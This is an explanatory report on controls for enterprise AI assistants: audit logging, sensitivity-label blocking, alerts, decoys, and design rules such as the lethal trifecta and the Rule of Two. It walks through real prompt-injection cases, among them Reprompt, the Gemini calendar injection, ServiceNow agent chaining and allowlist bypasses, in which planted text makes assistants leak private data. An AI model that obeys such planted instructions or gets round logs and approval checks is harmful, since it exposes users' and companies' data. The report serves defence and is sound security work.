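The software that opens the files and carries out the tool calls should write the record, because a model that has followed a planted instruction can't be trusted to report it. An attacker might also try to erase the evidence afterwards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends storage that only accepts additions, and hash chains, in which each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

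*h*ᵢ = *H*(recordᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

In a hash-chained log, changing Monday's record changes every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of Friday's hash can detect the change. But the chain can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

### A log with missing entries

That happened in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and files. According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit records identify the user, the time, and each file or email that Copilot accessed. They also include each item's sensitivity label, any policy that blocked access, and whether Microsoft detected an injection in the item. The records identify prompts and answers by number but don't include their text. The fields Microsoft describes list whole files and the plugins used, but not the passages that entered the prompt or the values passed to a tool.

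On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Microsoft's Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the file appearing in the audit log. He found that a user could cause this by changing how they asked for the summary. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August, and told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. Another researcher had reported the same problem a year earlier.

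Korman had found the flaw by accident while testing a monitoring product, so ordinary users had probably triggered it too. A missing entry from before the fix therefore doesn't prove that nobody read the file through Copilot. After the fix, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the test, and the audit record listed the files.

Datadog Security Labs found another logging gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Some changes to an agent's settings left no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. A company can look for such gaps by changing a setting or opening a file through the assistant, then checking that the expected entry appears.

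### Blocking by sensitivity label

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software checks data against rules and blocks uses that the rules forbid. Many rules depend on sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" that people or software attach to files and emails. An administrator can write a rule that keeps the contents of items with chosen labels out of Copilot's answers. If the rule works, it acts before any harm is done, unlike an alert.

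*DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) explains that the user sees a message saying some relevant content was left out because of the organisation's policy. Copilot searches with the user's own rights, so the message concerns files that the user could open anyway, which limits what it reveals.

A label doesn't block Copilot unless it also encrypts the file and withholds the right to extract its text. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a library can be full of files marked "Highly Confidential" with no rule excluding them from Copilot. A DLP rule doesn't change who may open a file. With the right label and rule, the assistant would keep the redundancy memo out of Ana's answer, but she could still find it by browsing the folder.

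The rule also does not apply to the memo if nobody labelled it, which is quite likely for a file saved in the wrong place two years ago. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to let companies keep unlabelled sensitive items out of its Cowork assistant's answers. Microsoft expects to release this feature in January 2027, but it would still depend on software having already classified the items correctly.

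Microsoft lists several other limits of the label rule:

- Copilot can still cite a blocked file, so a title such as "Spring redundancies, sales team" could give away the secret.
- The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations, or emails sent before 1 January 2025.
- DLP doesn't scan files that users upload with a prompt.
- A change to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

The same page limits the rule to files in Microsoft's online storage. Microsoft's 2026 notice *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* extends it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere, including on a user's own computer.

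Labels also have to follow data into new files, much as information-flow labels do. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) asked Copilot to turn a highly confidential conversation into a report, and the report automatically received the same label. He writes that since July 2026, files generated by Copilot inherit the highest label found in the data used. This avoids unlabelled copies of secrets, but even a harmless summary of a secret file gets the strict label.

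A strict rule can block legitimate work even when it works as intended. If the company excludes everything labelled "Highly Confidential" and the rule applies to Ben, the assistant can't help him with the pay run.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

In early 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that the label rule wasn't working for some of users' mail. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the notice, in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent replies presumably include the incoming emails they answer.

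Customers reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft's notice is dated 3 February, and a week later the company said it was rolling out a fix. TechInformed reported that the fix had reached most affected systems by 20 February. It also reported that the public copies of the notice omit when the fault began and how many companies and emails it affected.

The fault probably didn't show anyone mail they weren't allowed to open, because Copilot works with the signed-in user's permissions. But it broke a rule that companies relied on to keep certain text out of an AI system altogether, and the administrators who had set the rule had little reason to suspect the failure.

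The company could check the block independently by searching an audit log each night for any item that Copilot read even though its label should have excluded it. If the log had recorded these reads correctly, the search could have found the fault within a day of its first appearance.

The company could also test the rule directly. *Code Error* describes a test in which its author sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential, and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. By then the fix had reached his account, so he couldn't reproduce the fault. A company could repeat this test every day with a labelled message in each mail folder, so that it doesn't have to depend on the log.

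### Alerts on unusual reading

Monitoring software can compare what an account reads with what it usually reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes making this kind of comparison for the resources an agent opens, the order of its tool calls and the values it passes to them. The software can raise an alert based on how many files an account reads or how many folders or departments they come from. Either alert can detect someone using the assistant to copy a large part of the company's documents before leaving for a competitor.

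An alert based on the number of files read comes after the reading has begun. Software that counts continuously can raise it within minutes and perhaps suspend the account, whereas a nightly report arrives after the day's copying is done. A patient thief can also stay below the limit. If an employee normally reads 40 files a day and the alert goes off at 60, the thief can take 19 extra files a day, or 380 in 20 working days.

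An assistant makes ordinary reading look more unusual in the logs. A question about the office move might retrieve passages from five departments, although Ana would never have browsed all five. The company therefore needs to compare her with other people who use the assistant. Its alerts also need to count the events that the assistant generates. For example, when someone reads a file through Copilot, Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction instead of an ordinary file access, so an older alert that counts only file accesses would miss it.

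Monitoring the volume or breadth of access would not reveal the outsider's attack, because it needs only one salary file, which Ben opens regularly. The sequence of actions is more suspicious, because the assistant read a stranger's email, searched for salaries, and then sent mail to an address Ben had never used. An alert on that sequence would arrive just after the assistant had sent the file, unless the software held the message until someone had reviewed it.

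Failed attacks can give an earlier warning. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre expects most attackers to need several tries, so he recommends watching for failed tool calls. If the company's software blocks nine attempts to email files to the same unknown address, a security team that notices can block the sender before a tenth attempt succeeds.

Every alert also needs someone to review it. If a company with 1,000 employees raised an alert whenever someone read more files in a day than on 99.5% of their previous days, ordinary variation alone would produce about five alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take an hour and a quarter. Almost all would be false alarms because real theft is rare, just as injections are rare among harmless emails. Counting only files with strict labels would reduce the work but miss unlabelled files such as the memo.

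### Decoys

A decoy record, or honeytoken, is fake data that no legitimate task should touch, so any use of it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with the formal definition, which covers fake user accounts, files, database records and login credentials. Decoys should cause fewer false alarms than alerts based on access volume, because decoys have no normal level of use to compare with.

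Search by meaning makes this harder. If the company puts a fake salary file in a folder that Ana may read, an innocent question about pay grades could retrieve it, causing a false alarm and perhaps putting an invented salary in her answer. The company could instead put the decoy in the index with permissions that no employee has. The filter should then remove it from every search, so if it appears in a prompt, the filter has failed, and the alert can go off before the model answers. Such a decoy can't detect oversharing, where the filter correctly applies permissions that are themselves wrong.

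Decoy files placed among real payroll files are better at detecting bulk copying than single thefts. If 10 of 1,000 files are fake, a thief who takes 100 at random has about a 65% chance of taking at least one decoy, while a thief who takes only one file has a 1% chance.

Some decoy files send an alert to a server when opened. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that these often fail with language models, because the software that prepares a file for the model typically strips out the active content that sends the alert. The alert has to come from the search software's records instead.

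*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) uses decoys to protect access keys. The real keys stay in a store that only the tool software reads, while the model receives fake ones. If a fake key appears in the model's answer, the software can recognise it by an exact match, and the attacker gets nothing useful. But the design doesn't cover keys that leave in the arguments of a tool call, which is the route the outsider used for the salary file.

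### The costs of keeping records

A detailed log creates a second copy of the data it is meant to protect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls a complete log a "high-value target", since it may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning and personal data from retrieved files. If the company logs every passage in full, anyone who can read the log can read Ben's salary files without payroll clearance. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists insiders with access to logs among possible attackers and recommends dividing powers among several people. Microsoft similarly has a role that can edit Copilot's DLP rules but can't read prompts or answers.

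*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes of tool arguments and results instead of the raw content. This works well for long documents but not for salaries, because anyone who has the hash of a salary can hash every whole-pound amount up to £200,000 in well under a second and see which one matches. Hashing with a secret key that is stored elsewhere prevents this. Even then, an investigator who has only hashes can't read the planted instruction to learn how the attack worked.

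Keeping records can also create legal work. Besides the audit log, Microsoft stores a compliance record in the user's mailbox with Copilot's full response and a list of the files it consulted. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit could demand the listed files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly during a search.

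Deleting records sooner reduces these risks but limits investigations. Microsoft keeps audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, so a company that discovers a leak after seven months can't look up who read the file. A company could keep the names of users and files longer than the text of conversations, since the names are less revealing and often suffice to trace a leak.

Logging also affects employees' privacy. Ana might ask the assistant about sick pay, a complaint against her manager or her notice period, and her questions would reveal much more about her than a list of the files she opened. The company can encrypt the text of the questions and let investigators read it only for a specific alert, with a second person's approval and a record of each access. If employees think a manager may read every question, some will probably take their questions, and the company's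 documents, to a chatbot the company can't monitor.

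## How are the controls combined, and which would have stopped known failures?

Every control described so far leaves gaps, so a company has to decide which to use together. Security practitioners, Meta, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and OWASP have published advice on this.

### The rules

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the shortest rule, which is that no system should have all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes such a system fetch the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. Ben's assistant has all three, since it can read the salary files, reads mail from strangers and can send mail.

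Willison wrote the rule for users as well as developers. Someone who connects tools from several suppliers can combine all three capabilities without noticing, and no single supplier can fix this. A single tool can also combine them. For example, a GitHub connector could read public reports that anyone may file, open private code, and publish that code in a proposed change. The rule only covers data theft, so it allows an agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete company files, as long as the agent can't send anything.

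Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers deletion as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrusted input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta works through the choices for an email assistant. The last column applies them to Ben:

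| Property removed | Meta's example | What Ben loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from new suppliers and other strangers |
| B | It runs in a test environment with no sensitive data | Any help with his real mailbox |
| C | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to anyone new |

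An agent can also change configuration during a session. It could first browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision, usually by a person who approves the agent's actions.

That exception is risky, because people approve too many requests. Willison describes a test, published by Anthropic in August 2026, that involved 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode, which decides on such requests in the user's place, would have blocked 89%. An attacker may also be able to forge the request. The Hacker News mentions an attack that runs malicious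 code by exploiting people's trust in confirmation prompts in Claude Code and a Microsoft coding assistant.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of auto mode, in which none of 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against Anthropic's newest models. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample, up to 4% of all scenarios could be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package that a project's instructions tell the agent to run.

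The NCSC's advice, as David C sets it out, doesn't forbid any combination. It has four steps:

1. Make developers, security teams and whoever owns the risk aware that no product will remove it completely.
2. Design the system so that ordinary software limits what the model can do.
3. Make attacks harder, for example by marking untrusted text.
4. Log enough to recognise an attack, possibly including the model's full input and output.

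He warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and against filters for known phrases. The four steps suit systems that can't give up any of Meta's three properties, but they leave each company to judge how much risk it can accept, so two companies could follow all of them and still give their assistants very different powers.

OWASP's 2026 list ranks risks instead of prescribing a design, but its authors open with design advice. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes it: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone does fool the model. Several entries on the list turn this into specific measures:

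- Excessive agency, now third, means giving a model too many functions, permissions or decisions of its own. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP recommends fewer tools, each with narrower functions and permissions.
- Hidden context exposure covers system prompts, tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. Developers should assume that users can discover all of it, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), so none of it should contain a password.
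- Improper output handling now includes chat windows that automatically load outside images and other resources named in the model's answer.

The list covers models used as a component of an application. OWASP has a separate list, first published in December 2025, for agents that call tools, keep memories and act on other systems. A company that lets its assistant send email needs both lists. In September, OWASP (2026) announced the donation of the Agent Control Standard, a specification meant to help developers enforce such limits while an agent runs.

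OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may get an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised, so security teams also have to verify on whose behalf the agent acts.

All of this advice relies on limits outside the model. The main disagreement is over an agent that needs private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, all at once. Willison advises against building or using one, Meta accepts it under supervision, and David C would accept it if the organisation can tolerate the remaining risk.

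### Four flaws in real products

Security researchers found all four of the following flaws. The published accounts describe demonstrations, and none reports that a criminal used the flaw.

**EchoLeak** was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June 2025, Willison listed a newly reported Copilot exploit as an example of his trifecta. Copilot works with the signed-in user's rights, so any data that user could open was at risk, and a permission filter on the search would have let it through. Willison writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws on his list, usually by blocking the route that carried the data out. Blocking that route would interrupt an attack like EchoLeak even if the model obeyed the planted text.

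In January 2026, the security company Varonis described **Reprompt**, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. According to The Hacker News, the link could carry a prompt that Copilot accepted as if the user had entered it. The attacker's server could then send further instructions, even after the user closed the chat. The data at risk included summaries of files the user had opened that day, where the user lived, and holiday plans.

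Two boundaries failed. First, Copilot treated text from a link as a user's request, so even a model perfectly trained to rank users above tools might have obeyed it. Second, its safeguard against leaks checked only the first request. Microsoft could have interrupted the attack by showing the user the link's text and waiting for approval, by applying the safeguard to every request, or by blocking connections to unknown servers. A log of the opening prompt wouldn't have shown what was stolen, because the later instructions came from the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

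Days later, Miggo Security showed that an outsider could plant an instruction for Google's Gemini in a calendar invitation. The Hacker News reports that the instruction had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then created a new event, wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into its description, and gave the user a harmless answer. With many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

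Gemini was allowed to read the meetings because the user was. The failure was copying them into a new event that more people could see. An information-flow check would have stopped this by comparing who could see the event with who was allowed to see the meetings. A fixed plan would also have stopped it, because answering a question about Tuesday's meetings doesn't require creating an event.

This case also shows why a company shouldn't count only email and web access as the "way out". An assistant that can write to a shared calendar, a support ticket or a database field can leak data without contacting any outside server. Meta's third property explicitly includes any change the agent can make, so it covers these writes.

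ServiceNow sells software for support tickets and other office processes, in which specialised AI agents can call on each other. In late 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni planted an instruction in a ticket. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the agent handling the ticket then called on others, such as one that could read customer records and one that could send email. An attacker could use this to obtain sensitive data from someone else's ticket. The agents worked with the permissions of whoever triggered them, often an administrator.

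ServiceNow told Costello that the system was operating "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello says the only fix is to put a person in the loop, which would undercut the automation, and argues that the feature should at least be off by default.

Other controls could have interrupted the attack. Software could stop an agent that sorts tickets from calling one that sends mail. It could also limit the whole chain of agents to the rights of the person who wrote the ticket, as in Conflux, so that a customer's text could never make the agents retrieve another customer's records. Either rule would block some useful work, such as automatically looking up an account and emailing the customer about it.

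A developer who checked each of these agents separately against the Rule of Two might have found nothing wrong, because one reads untrusted tickets, another reads private records, and a third sends mail. The agents have all three properties only when they work together, so a company has to count the properties across every agent that can pass work to another.

### Holes in the list of approved destinations

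Since blocking the way out would have interrupted most of these attacks, it may seem enough to let an assistant contact only approved destinations. Cases that Willison has collected show how such lists fail:

- Salesforce's list still included a web domain that had expired. Researchers registered it and demonstrated that they could receive customers' contact details.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office assistant, could contact only approved domains, but one of them was Anthropic's own. Researchers showed that a planted instruction could make the assistant upload files to an attacker's account there.
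- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain outside images, so opening one could leak data, including links that let anyone download the user's files.
- Claude's web tool opened only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site on which Claude's choice of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

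Anthropic fixed the last of these vulnerabilities by stopping the tool from following links it finds on pages. This protects the user's data but makes it harder for Claude to explore a site.

In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker, though an injection can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode isn't meant for everyone because it reduces what ChatGPT can do, and recommended it for people at higher risk. Willison approves of the design because it relies on fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. He also concludes that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

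### Why are there so few recorded incidents?

Prompt injection ranked first in the list OWASP published on 4 August 2026, for the third edition in a row. Coker reports that it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. According to Invicti, incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners counted for the rest; OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

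OWASP says the difference exists because security teams work hard to block injections, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. Invicti goes further and says low incident counts mean the defences are working, but the counts can't establish this because they could have other causes.

Criminals appear to have made little use of prompt injection so far, perhaps because ordinary phishing works well enough and doesn't require them to know which assistant a company uses. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection, though he expected something expensive to happen eventually. People do try it on a small scale, for example by hiding injections in real résumés.

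Companies may also fail to notice attacks. A victim of the Gemini flaw would have received a normal answer, and a victim of Reprompt might have seen only a Copilot page opening. A company that logs only the chat may have no record of the attack.

Finally, attacks and flaws may go unreported or be recorded as something else. OWASP drew its incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to Help Net Security. If a vendor considers a behaviour intended, as ServiceNow did, that behaviour may never get an entry in a vulnerability database. A company that discovers a leak may keep it quiet. If the company reports it, the record may include the assistant's disclosure of sensitive data but not the injection that caused it.

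These explanations can all be partly true, and companies' logs could help tell them apart. The logs should contain many blocked attempts if defences are stopping many attacks, and few if attackers have shown little interest. A company could also look for unnoticed attacks by searching old records for cases where its assistant read a stranger's text and then sent data to a new address.

David C's comparison with databases is a reason not to rely on the low count. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

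### The company assistant, configured twice

Suppose the company first offers its assistant only as a **read-only document search**. It has access to private files, and some of those files contain text from outsiders, so it must have no way to send data out or change anything. It needs these controls:

- The search runs with the user's rights, and software checks the permissions of each passage again just before it enters the prompt.
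- The assistant has no tools that write, send or browse the web.
- The chat window loads no outside images or link previews, and shows outside addresses as plain text.
- Each user has a separate cache and memory.
- Folder owners review files that seem too widely shared, and a log records every passage the model receives.

A planted instruction can still distort an answer, so the assistant should show the passages it used. Marking or screening untrusted text is easy to add, but the protection against theft doesn't depend on it.

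The second configuration is an **agent that reads and sends mail**. It needs the same controls on searching and display, and several more because it has a way out:

- Software separates the work into two kinds of session. A session that reads new mail can't search documents or send anything. A session that can send mail starts afresh from a request that Ben types, and its search leaves out files that came from outside the company.
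- Code fixes which sending or changing calls the task may use before the model reads any documents.
- For each message, code checks whether the recipient may read everything the message draws on. If not, it asks Ben, showing the exact recipient, text and attachments instead of the model's description of them.
- Code limits the number of messages per task, records every tool call, and alerts the security team to blocked ones.

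The check on each message is necessary even in a session without outside files, because an employee may have pasted a stranger's text into a memo.

| Task | Document search | Agent that sends mail |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks when the office is moving | Works | Works |
| Ben wants a summary of his new mail | Not available | Works, in a session that can't search documents or send mail |
| Ben wants a report sent to an address he types | He sends it himself | Works if the recipient may read the report; otherwise it asks him |
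| Ben wants the report sent to "the address in this email" | He sends it himself | Software extracts the address and Ben confirms it |
| Ben wants the year-end checklist carried out | It explains the steps | Works only for a version his manager has approved |
| Ben wants strangers' questions answered overnight from company files | Not available | Drafts wait until he approves them |

Ben would notice the lost convenience most in the last three rows, where the assistant's actions depend partly on a document or a stranger's email. Ana rarely needs the assistant to send anything, so the company can give her the document search and reserve the agent for employees whose work justifies the extra controls.
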